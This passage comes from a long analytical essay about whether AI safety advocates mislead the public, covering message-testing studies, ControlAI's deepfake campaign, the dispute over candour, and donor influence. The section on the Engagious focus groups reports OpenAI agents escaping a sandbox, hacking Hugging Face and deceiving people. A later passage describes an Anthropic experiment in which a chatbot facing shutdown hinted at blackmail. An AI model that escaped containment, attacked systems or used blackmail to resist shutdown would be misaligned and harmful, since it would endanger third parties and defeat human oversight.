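The "UK group" in Ng's letter was almost certainly Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Seismic's test had no environmental message, so Ng cannot have learned from it that environmental concerns resonate. Social Change Lab's trial appeared in March 2026, the same month as his letter, and environmental harm ranked highest in it. His remark about jobs and children fits Seismic's results better, because the British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. He may have been combining the two studies.

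Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. It preregistered the trial, recording its plan before collecting the data, so it could not quietly choose the analysis with the most striking result. Random assignment is an advantage over Seismic's survey because, if people who read about the environment are more willing to act than people who read about extinction, the reading is the likely cause.

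On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 100 does not mean that every reader was ready to act. Just over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more ready to act on harms happening now.

Extinction came last in both studies, but jobs came first in the United States and well behind the environment in Britain. The difference may be due to the country, the method, or the lack of an environmental message for Seismic's respondents to choose. An advocate who wanted a poll-tested substitute for extinction would have picked a different message depending on which study they used.

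Ng was right that Social Change Lab's work was more than academic curiosity, because the group intended campaigners to use it. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, it asked for $52,750 to run message experiments in Britain and the United States, study past movements and interview their leaders. It wanted to give AI safety campaigners and funders evidence they could use immediately, and it promised to advise at least two major advocacy organisations on messaging and brief at least five large funders.

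The application does not show who paid for the trial that followed. Social Change Lab said it had raised about $240,000 in the previous 12 months for its work on climate, animal rights and AI. The funders it named include the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity concerned with poverty, but not Coefficient Giving. Given its climate work and these funders, Social Change Lab may well care about the environment for its own sake.

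Social Change Lab also hoped to connect separate causes. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it described campaigns against particular harms, such as the one that got San Francisco to ban facial recognition, as sparks that had "yet to connect and take flame", and contrasted them with the climate movement, which had turned scattered concerns into a global demand. A critic could call this a plan to recruit other people's supporters. Trade unions and environmental groups form coalitions in the same way, and the practice is deceptive only if the organisers conceal the coalition's purpose.

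The trial's timing also limits how much it can explain. Ng wrote that a flood of messages about warfare and the environment was "already underway", but the study he cited was at most a few weeks old. By then hundreds of local groups across the United States were fighting data centres over water, noise and electricity bills, and they had held up more than $150 billion of construction in 2025. PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London that February, drew about 300 people. A movement that small did not create the opposition to data centres, though it might hope to benefit from it.

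### The focus groups of summer 2026

Engagious, an American research firm, gives the most explicit description of how to move an audience from one concern to another. For its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the firm played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on four days in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel, so the researchers can see which sentences win them over or lose them.

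Engagious recommends a four-step script. It starts with current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy. The second step describes an emerging problem, the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment. The third is about the future, when people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI might threaten people by itself. The last step presents the regulations that the audience should support.

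The firm explains this order by saying it had expected to begin with people's present concerns, "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. The report does not name the client, whose identity is unknown. Engagious calls the script "pro-safety" and tested it against an "opposition" script, so the client presumably favours regulation, but it is not yet known whether the client is a group that used to campaign on extinction alone.

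Critics will find the phrase about credibility damning, and the practice it describes is questionable. Being right about the noise of a data centre doesn't make a speaker right about superintelligence, and a script that encourages listeners to carry their trust from one subject to the other exploits faulty reasoning. But it isn't a bait-and-switch, because speakers who follow the script tell listeners about the catastrophic risks before asking them to support anything.

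The plan didn't work very well either. In the July round, participants heard about their present concerns first and still found the catastrophic risks implausible, so the credibility earned on jobs and children had not carried over. As evidence for those risks, the script had cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real event, and many participants began to take the danger seriously.

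### The Hugging Face incident as a message

The event was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a sandboxed testing environment. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune also reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Engagious tested a version of the event in which the model escapes, hacks others and engages in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and Engagious writes that many were horrified.

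Engagious was rewriting the script when the full extent of the incident became known, and it calls the timing serendipitous. The word sounds callous, and using the incident this way is opportunism in the ordinary sense. But the new script makes a better argument than the earlier one, because it cites an event that people could look up instead of relying on their trust in three executives with companies to promote. Staff at the companies also took the incident seriously, as the July letter shows, and their concern did not come from a focus group.

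A listener could still draw too strong a conclusion from the incident. It is good evidence that AI agents can get out of a test environment and attack computers nobody told them to attack, but weaker evidence of extinction risk, which involves further steps that such an incident doesn't demonstrate. Engagious said participants had seen "science fiction becoming science reality", and several brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The new script itself mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so it may have prompted them to think of the films.

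The July and August scripts also differed in other ways. Engagious replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising, because users did not think AI had made them dumber. Comparing the two rounds therefore can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story. The report also gives no scores or participant numbers, and it calls the opposition script's arguments weak. They included the promise of an infinitely patient tutor for children, which Marc Andreessen had made in 2023. A campaign that relied on these results might be unprepared for a better opponent.

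### Who raised these concerns first

In Ng's account, one group of people stopped warning about extinction and started warning about job losses. But other people already held the concerns this group supposedly adopted. In October 2023, Schneier on Security (2023) described separate camps in the AI debate, each with its own vocabulary, and listed mass unemployment and prejudiced algorithms among the fears that competed with fears of catastrophe.

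The pause letter of March 2023, the best-known document of the extinction campaign, also raised the loss of jobs. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors present the letter as resting on one rhetorical question, about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, but it asked four in a row, including whether to "automate away all the jobs". They also cite interviews showing that many early signatories cared more about present problems than about extinction. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt took this as a sign that the letter had used respectable names to promote an extreme cause. It is also evidence that people with different worries were already working together three years before the alleged swap.

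Groups with no known interest in extinction also run message tests. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises campaigners on how to talk about bias and fairness. Blue Rose Research tested Democratic messages about AI and the cost of living, and drew a complaint much like Ng's. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, accused the firm of "optimizing disinformation" but accepted that the public's anxieties about AI were not manufactured. Ng likewise writes that job losses, children's welfare, the environment and AI in warfare all deserve serious attention.

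His stronger complaint is that campaigners exaggerate. He argues that data centres are far more efficient than the public believes, and that companies that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. If he is right, an advocate who repeats those companies' excuses is spreading an error, whatever the motive. But in the layoffs example, the exaggeration began with employers, who are not part of any campaign to stop AI.

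Not all advocates have stopped talking about extinction. In April 2026, a month after Ng's letter, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an event in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change were learning how to warn their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Some advocates evidently either hadn't seen the surveys or disagreed with them.

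### Whether the rules would help

Changing an argument is harmless when the proposed remedy also addresses the new harm. An anti-smoking campaign that learns that teenagers ignore warnings about lung cancer can talk about bad breath instead, because quitting helps with both. The change is harder to defend in the AI case if campaigners use one harm to promote a rule that would do nothing about it.

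Seismic's paper is too general to judge in this way, because it calls for measures against AI's risks without choosing a particular law. Engagious names specific rules, under which the Department of Energy would test AI systems, developers would report incidents and have a "kill switch" for emergencies, and the government would tighten export controls on chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

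| Concern in the script | Rule in the script that would address it |
|---|---|
| Jobs | None |
| Data centres | More say for citizens |
| Harm to children | None directly, though states could act |
| Dehumanisation | None |
| Privacy | None |
| A model that escapes and hacks others | Federal tests, incident reports, kill switch |
| People using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control | Federal tests, export controls |
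| AI that threatens people by itself | Federal tests, kill switch |

Only one of the five present concerns gets a rule of its own, while every emerging or future danger gets at least two. Broader rules could narrow the gap, for example by making developers report injuries to children as incidents. Existing laws give little reason to expect this, since the incidents California's SB 53 covers mostly involve catastrophic risk or loss of control. The package would not help a listener who supports it because she fears losing her job.

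This mismatch is the best evidence for Ng's charge, and it would exist even if everyone involved were sincere. It doesn't prove a bait-and-switch, because the script lists the rules openly and a listener can see that none of them protects her job. Raising jobs and children may not even have been necessary, since participants in the July round supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that testing and incident reports are popular in themselves. Engagious did not test the rules on people who had heard nothing about jobs or children, so it can't tell how much those subjects added to support.

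Present harms are a better argument for the most radical demands than for the moderate ones. A pause in developing more capable models would delay the automation of some jobs, and a moratorium on data centres would spare people nearby the noise. Compulsory testing of whether models can help make biological weapons would do neither. A campaigner who openly wants a pause can therefore talk about jobs more honestly than one who wants only audits.

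What happens to the data centre clause may eventually show how seriously the sponsors take the present concerns. Negotiators often give up the least important part of a package to save the rest. If they gave up that clause and the sponsors celebrated anyway, people who joined because of a nearby data centre would have good reason to feel cheated.

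## Campaigning on other issues and the dispute over candour

Advocates' actions are better evidence of their intentions than surveys and focus groups, which show what consultants advised them to say. Some groups and organisers who mainly fear extinction have campaigned on deepfakes, or want to campaign on data centres and children. Critics think this disguises their main concern, but the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy, would have recognised it as a normal way to get a law passed.

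### Solutions that wait for a problem

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He found that a solution is often developed before officials notice a problem for it to solve. Specialists work on a proposal for years while hardly anyone else is interested. Meanwhile, public attention moves from one problem to another, and elections change what politicians are willing to do. Occasionally a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and the proposal can pass. Kingdon called this a policy window. People who prepare for such a window, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, attach their proposal to whichever problem the public is worried about at the time.

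Supporters of federal money for buses and urban railways, for example, first presented it as a remedy for traffic jams. They presented the same policy as a way to clean the air when pollution became a popular concern, and as a way to save fuel during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Nobody was cheated, because a full bus reduces traffic, pollution and fuel use.

Sincere and insincere advocates both wait for policy windows, so the problem an advocate chooses to campaign on is weak evidence of bad faith. Better tests are whether the advocate wants the advertised policy and whether supporters can find out about the rest of the programme.

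### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, warned openly of extinction from the start. According to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group formed in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, to oppose responsible scaling policies, which are AI companies' own safety rules. The press coverage it lists from that month includes the headline "Artificial Intelligence has a one in four chance of destroying us" and another on voters' support for banning deepfakes and their view that AI should not become more intelligent than people.

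That winter ControlAI switched to campaigning against deepfakes. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* dates the new campaign from December 2023 to June 2024. Sixty-four legislators in Britain's national and devolved parliaments backed it, as did an international coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, its text for legislators, called for legal liability for everyone who produces deepfake technology, makes deepfakes or helps to spread them. Neither that statement nor *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), the group's explanation for the public, mentioned extinction or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

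*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), written for ControlAI, sets out the policy in detail. Making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes. Companies that supply models or computing power would have to monitor their customers and cut off those who misused the service.

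A critic alleging a bait-and-switch could best point to the duties on suppliers. Miotti and Wasil expected that under their rules, malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through services that a company can shut off. This would have threatened developers who let anyone download their models. Suppliers of computing power would also have to verify their customers' identities, and Miotti and Wasil cite an argument that such checks help governments deal with "sudden threats from AI systems". Both rules would also help someone who wants to control superintelligence.

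The restriction on downloads also has an obvious use against deepfakes, since nobody can recall software once people have downloaded it. The duty on suppliers of computing power would do less against them, because making a deepfake takes so little computing. Miotti and Wasil themselves mention free apps that make one in under 30 seconds.

ControlAI behaved like a group that wanted the ban. It hired parliamentary lawyers to help draft a bill, wrote an amendment that an MP could attach to other legislation, and asked for volunteers to propose either one. It was trying hard to deliver what it had advertised, unlike a shop that advertises a television it avoids selling. But it stopped campaigning for the ban in June 2024 with no liability for developers in place. An election had just dissolved Parliament and ended the pending bills, which explains the timing, but ControlAI did not resume the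 campaign with the new Parliament.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's later strategy, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that the group ran several short early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and concentrated on superintelligence once it had raised the money. This is opportunism in the ordinary sense. ControlAI would probably have been pleased to see deepfakes banned, but a ban was not its leaders' main concern.

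The group's larger aim was public, and anyone who looked up the group in January 2024 could have found the headlines from October. Miotti and Wasil's conclusion also refers readers to two of their earlier papers, one about extinction and one about a treaty to cap computing power worldwide. But few legislators read the references of a policy paper, and the statement they endorsed contained no hint of the larger aim.

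Since November 2024, ControlAI has briefed UK lawmakers on extinction risk and asked them to support a separate statement that names this risk. Lord Clement-Jones and the MP Ben Lake have endorsed both statements, so ControlAI did not simply count supporters of its deepfake campaign as opponents of superintelligence. The deepfake campaign does not seem to explain ControlAI's mailing list either. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) puts the list at more than 200,000 people and finds that their letter-writing grew mainly in the second half of 2025, a year after the deepfake campaign ended.

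On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI now plainly asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. By September 2026 some legislators were asking for the same thing. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in both Britain and the United States.

### Data centres and children

Environmental groups and trade unions, not AI safety groups, have led much of the national campaign against data centres. In June 2026 the environmental group Food & Water Watch organised a letter in which more than 520 organisations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of very large data centres. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth among the signatories.

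Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill for such a moratorium. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed it as a way to protect "local communities and humanity", openly citing the risk to humanity alongside local concerns. Sanders has heard the extinction argument from its best-known proponents. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026).

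Some safety campaigners want to join these causes. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his main concern was extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or about a data centre. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, calls such worries symptoms and billionaires who answer to nobody the disease. In McCoy's view, the local fight and the larger one therefore have the same opponent.

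Companies train and run AI in data centres, so a campaigner who fears extinction from AI has a real reason to want a moratorium on data centres. This makes a bait-and-switch unlikely, but she and the residents allied with her could still fall out over a compromise. Suppose a company offers to move its data centre 50 miles into the desert, build its own power plant and recycle its water. The offer gives the residents what they wanted but does nothing to slow AI development. If she urges them to reject it without telling them why, she is using them.

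Child-safety laws are different because most would hardly slow the development of advanced AI. In February 2026, for example, 33 British MPs signed a motion asking the government to restrict children's access to chatbots based on the risk of mental harm. A campaigner who fears extinction and works for such a rule cares about children too, hopes to gain allies, or quite possibly both.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes this approach. He told Transformer that demands that rally a crowd, such as data centre moratoriums and child-safety legislation, do not necessarily make good policy. He also fears that a movement that takes on everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction. While critics suspect advocates of using child safety to get the public to accept a pause, Leicht worries that the public will get child-safety measures and the pause will never be raised.

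AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration, published that March, that sets out a coalition's various demands in 34 principles. The declaration's supporters include the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and faith groups. Keeping humans in charge is the first of its five themes, so a union that signed for other reasons could see what else it was supporting.

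The declaration and the two organisers are candid, but they are a small sample. Interviews with Sherman and McCoy can't establish how safety groups in general behave at a planning meeting about a data centre.

### Paid videos

In April 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI safety groups were paying for videos by people with large online audiences. Paid videos gave ControlAI a much larger audience than its own YouTube channel did, according to figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. All the videos on the channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

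Some of these videos leave out the direst forecasts and instead discuss how quickly AI is improving or how existing systems have behaved unexpectedly. Others are explicit, such as a collaboration with ControlAI titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for video makers, required 60% of their output to concern AI's effects on society, but they could meet this requirement by discussing automation at work.

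A video that explains how fast AI is improving usually does not advertise a policy, so the charge of bait-and-switch fits it poorly. Leaving out extinction may even be more honest when the presenter does not share the sponsor's fear of it. Hank Green, who made the paid post for SciShow, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so he would have misled his viewers by predicting doom as if he believed it.

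Viewers need to know who paid the creator. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute publish their aims, so a viewer who sees either name can easily look them up. A sponsored episode normally carries a notice naming the sponsor. A grant or fellowship is easier to miss, especially if the creator keeps posting about AI after it ends.

The article's most troubling example is an exaggerated video title. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted at blackmail. Few people watched until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The people in the experiment were fictional, but someone who saw only the title could easily have thought they were real.

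### Leahy and Alfour's accusation

The harshest attack on advocates who hide their aims came from other advocates. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and his colleague Alfour accused much of the field of dishonesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They described a way of thinking they said they had often met. An advocate privately believes that all progress towards human-level AI should stop but thinks this is impossible, so the advocate campaigns for something modest and keeps quiet about the rest in order to be taken seriously.

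Leahy and Alfour called this lying, which they defined as "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", and said that good intentions did not excuse it. They also thought it was bad strategy, because every advocate who praised the companies' scaling policies made those who wanted a halt look like a fringe, which companies then used against them. They wanted leading organisations to announce that AI progress would stop in a sane world, and that there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die if it did not stop.

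This definition is broader than the usual meaning of lying, and broader than paltering, which requires a true but misleading statement, because it counts silence alone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, objected that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and would be dishonest only if they denied preferring $20.

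Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, whose organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had promoted scaling policies. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult and would probably require clearer evidence of danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, called the essay misleading and needlessly adversarial. He disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people it criticised. His main objection was that these people did not hold the belief they were supposedly hiding. Many of them thought measures short of a halt could bring the risk below 10%. Greenblatt roughly estimated the risk at 35% and believed that well-made scaling policies enforced by a regulator could reduce it to less than 5%. Many also doubted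 that pausing only the training of larger models would help much, and thought a useful pause would have to stop the production of advanced chips.

If Greenblatt was right about his friends, most of the accusation fails, because people who promote a moderate policy they believe in are not hiding anything. But his estimate depends on enforcement, and no regulator enforced the scaling policies of 2023. Anthropic has since loosened its own. Advocates who believed that only compulsory policies would work, but praised the voluntary ones without saying so, would still have misled people.

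Another commenter, Joe Collman, identified a smaller but better-supported fault. ARC had called scaling policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Collman thought this wording suggested, without argument, that a moratorium was not worth considering. Greenblatt conceded that ARC should have said its conclusion was not obvious, but he did not think the omission was a huge error.

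Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, replied that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without very strong evidence, because the accusation makes further discussion almost impossible. He also pointed out that ControlAI, which was campaigning against the same scaling policies, was anonymous. Its website soon named its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture and was connected with an essay about candour.

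### Candour in Washington

The dispute soon led to a more careful discussion, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington, where she became more sympathetic to people who keep quiet about extinction.

OliviaJ had heard second-hand of somebody in a congressional office whose colleagues took them less seriously after they mentioned extinction. Because of this, and because the idea takes a long time to explain, she was often tempted to mention it briefly and then discuss whatever was "inferentially closest and still true", such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. But she worried that the usual talk of balancing innovation and safety did not sound like it came from people who thought everyone might die. Officials could come away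 not knowing how frightened the advocates were, even if everything they had heard was true.

Habryka objected to people who asked friends not to reveal their beliefs or their connections with other advocates, not to people who found extinction hard to explain. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he says he had often heard of people in Washington recruiting like-minded colleagues into important policy jobs while asking them to play down how well they knew each other. He predicted that officials would react with something like McCarthyism if they discovered a close-knit group with a strong shared ideology in positions of power.

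OliviaJ's provisional rule was that advocates may keep their distance from a movement, but must answer honestly when asked about it and must not ask others to play down the connection. The rule can be difficult to apply. When a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how likely apocalyptic AI risks were and how soon they might come, he answered "I don't know". Habryka criticised the answer as evasive, but Matheny may have been telling the truth.

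Both speakers agreed with part of Leahy and Alfour's essay but distrusted its source. Habryka said that Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would make diplomacy with the company harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's version is accurate, Alfour had recently used the kind of tactical silence the essay condemned.

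### The deepfake campaign judged by its leaders' standard

The deepfake campaign began less than two months after Leahy and Alfour published their definition of lying. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and Alfour designed its current strategy. By their definition, a group that expects superintelligence to threaten everyone but gives legislators a statement only about deepfakes is at least close to lying.

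Alfour came close to admitting this in February 2026. He argued that the AI safety community keeps inventing respectable projects that avoid telling the public about extinction, a habit he called "The Spectre". He wrote that ControlAI had also "engaged with" it, and listed the deepfake campaign among the examples.

Habryka, commenting under Alfour's essay, called the deepfake campaign misleading, saying that it exaggerated the problem and relied on extremely cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, choosing deepfakes mostly to slow down AI. Alfour answered that deepfakes make fraud easier, that anyone with a photograph on the internet is vulnerable, and that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent. He did not say in that reply why ControlAI had picked the issue.

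One statistic illustrates Habryka's complaint. ControlAI told the public that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023, a figure from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The percentage doesn't show how common such fraud is, because it would be the same whether cases rose from one to 31 or from a million to 31 million. Deepfakes did harm people, however. Miotti and Wasil describe a New Jersey school where more than 30 girls learned in October 2023 that classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them.

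### Present concerns first, or extinction first

Sherman and McCoy argue on practical grounds for starting with present concerns. Protests about superintelligence attract few people, and McCoy argues that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up. The message tests support their case as far as public opinion goes.

Alfour bases his case for the direct approach on ControlAI's experience with legislators. He says that experts warned ControlAI against talking to politicians about extinction, and that some recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI ignored them, and 112 UK lawmakers supported its campaign in little more than a year. A critic in the comments objected that only 35 of them were MPs, about 5% of the House of Commons, and that roughly as many had signed the motion about chatbots. The critic looked up five of the MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken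 publicly about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or something about deepfakes, indecent images or data centres.

ControlAI has tried both approaches, which allows a rough comparison. It gained 64 supporters in the seven months of the deepfake campaign, or about nine a month. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) counts more than 110 supporters for a statement on superintelligence over the 14 months to January 2026, or about eight a month. The group was more experienced by then and was dealing with a different Parliament, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But they give little support to the idea that politicians will only listen to advocates who start with another issue. Signing a statement is easy for a politician, and neither campaign has yet produced the law it asked for.

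### Emphasis, paltering and unclear cases

These judgements are based on the ordinary standard rather than Leahy and Alfour's stricter one. Under the ordinary standard, advocates may choose what to stress but may not create a false belief.

| Conduct | Judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI asks for a deepfake ban and does not mention superintelligence | Selective emphasis | Evidence that it dodged a legislator's question about its other aims |
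| ControlAI quotes a 3,000% rise in fraud with no starting number | Paltering, if it knew how little the figure meant | Evidence that it thought the figure gave a fair picture |
| An adviser discusses biological weapons because extinction takes too long to explain | Selective emphasis | The adviser privately thinks the weapons are a minor danger |
| An adviser asks friends to hide their connection from officials | Concealment, which is worse than emphasis | A real threat of persecution |
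| A sponsored video leaves out extinction | Selective emphasis | A hidden sponsor |
| A video title promises "murder" in an experiment with fictional people | Paltering | A title that makes the fiction clear |
| Safety groups join campaigns on data centres and children | Too little evidence | Their response to a deal that satisfies only the residents or parents |

ControlAI's motive for choosing deepfakes is also uncertain. The group's actions are compatible with Alfour's remark about funding, Habryka's guess about slowing AI, and a sincere wish to protect victims. Its internal plans from December 2023 would be much better evidence than anything either man wrote two years later.

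## The charge of bought influence

The last of the six charges is that donors have bought the influence AI safety advocates have in universities, newsrooms and government. Critics who make it usually argue that when a donor pays a group that calls for rules the donor would gain from, the group's talk of catastrophe must be a cover for the donor's interests. Marc Andreessen makes a short version of this argument when he claims that paid advocates are probably bootleggers.

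The argument mixes three separate questions: who pays, whether the public can find out, and whether the money changed what anybody said. Grant records and election filings often show who pays. Whether the public can find out depends on what the donor and the recipient published, and when. The effect on what people say is much harder to establish, because donors mostly choose recipients who already agree with them.

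A funder's choice of whom to support can distort a debate even if everybody in it is sincere. Suppose a senator's office wants an AI expert but has no money to hire one. Of the 100 people who would take the job, 20 worry mainly about extinction (the numbers are invented). If a foundation offers to pay the salary of any of those 20, the office will probably take one, and the senator will then hear a lot about extinction from somebody who believes what they say. The foundation has helped decide whose opinion the senator hears without paying anybody to change their opinion.

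### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, co-author of that autumn's licensing framework, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

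A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other organisations run similar programmes. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy also had close links to Anthropic. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz said he would put any returns back into philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he has little to gain personally, though he may still want a company he believes in to do well.

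Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website, but its director did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought the use of an intermediary suggested an attempt to mask the source of the money. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

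There is little evidence that the fellows changed any senator's position. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing, but Sam Altman had proposed licences to Blumenthal's own subcommittee in May, so the senator did not need a fellow to tell him about the idea. Some critics thought the network was promoting licences to protect companies such as Anthropic, but Jack Clark of Anthropic had tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

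The research organisation RAND is a better example of influence. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In April that year, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document was not final. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action.

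So RAND did influence policy after taking the money, but this doesn't show that the funding changed RAND's positions. Matheny was already prominent in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy let him spend the grants at his own discretion, which suggests that the funder trusted his existing views. RAND says its rules prevent funders from affecting its conclusions. If drafts changed after a funder read them, that would be evidence against this claim.

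### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Critics alleged that Dan Hendrycks had an ordinary financial motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes security tools for AI models.

In July 2024, Brandon Gorrell argued in the online magazine Pirate Wires that Hendrycks might profit from a market that his own organisation's bill, SB 1047, would create. Developers would have needed test results to show the outside auditors the bill required, and Gray Swan's product Shade could help produce them. Hendrycks replied that the auditors would, like accountants, check whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were any good. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer audits.

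Gorrell replied that such an auditor still needs data, which a tool like Shade would have to collect. He had a point, because a company can profit from an audit rule without being the auditor. But developers could have bought such tools elsewhere or built their own, and Gorrell did not estimate how much of the business Gray Swan would win. He also had to correct the article, which had wrongly said that a new state agency could designate the auditors.

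The accusation is strongest on disclosure. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, before Gray Swan launched publicly. Unless he told them, the legislators could not easily have known that he part-owned a company in the same field. He evidently understood this kind of problem, since he told TIME that he avoids conflicts of interest by advising Elon Musk's xAI for $1 a year and holding no equity.

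On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and said it would never become a compliance auditor. It did not disclose the size of the stake, which Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued at about $20 million. That figure is largely a forecast because the company had only just launched, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot of money to give up.

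Hendrycks's divestment removed the motive that Gorrell had alleged, and the Center's political arm kept backing SB 1047 until the governor vetoed it in September. Someone who wanted the bill to increase Gray Swan's sales would have had little reason to continue. But Hendrycks divested only after critics had raised the conflict, so his decision is better evidence of his motives than of whether he had been open enough before.

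### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed critics for documents to try to find out who was paying them. It was defending a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to become a for-profit business, and it suspected that he or other rivals were behind groups that opposed the plan. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* identified seven nonprofits that received subpoenas.

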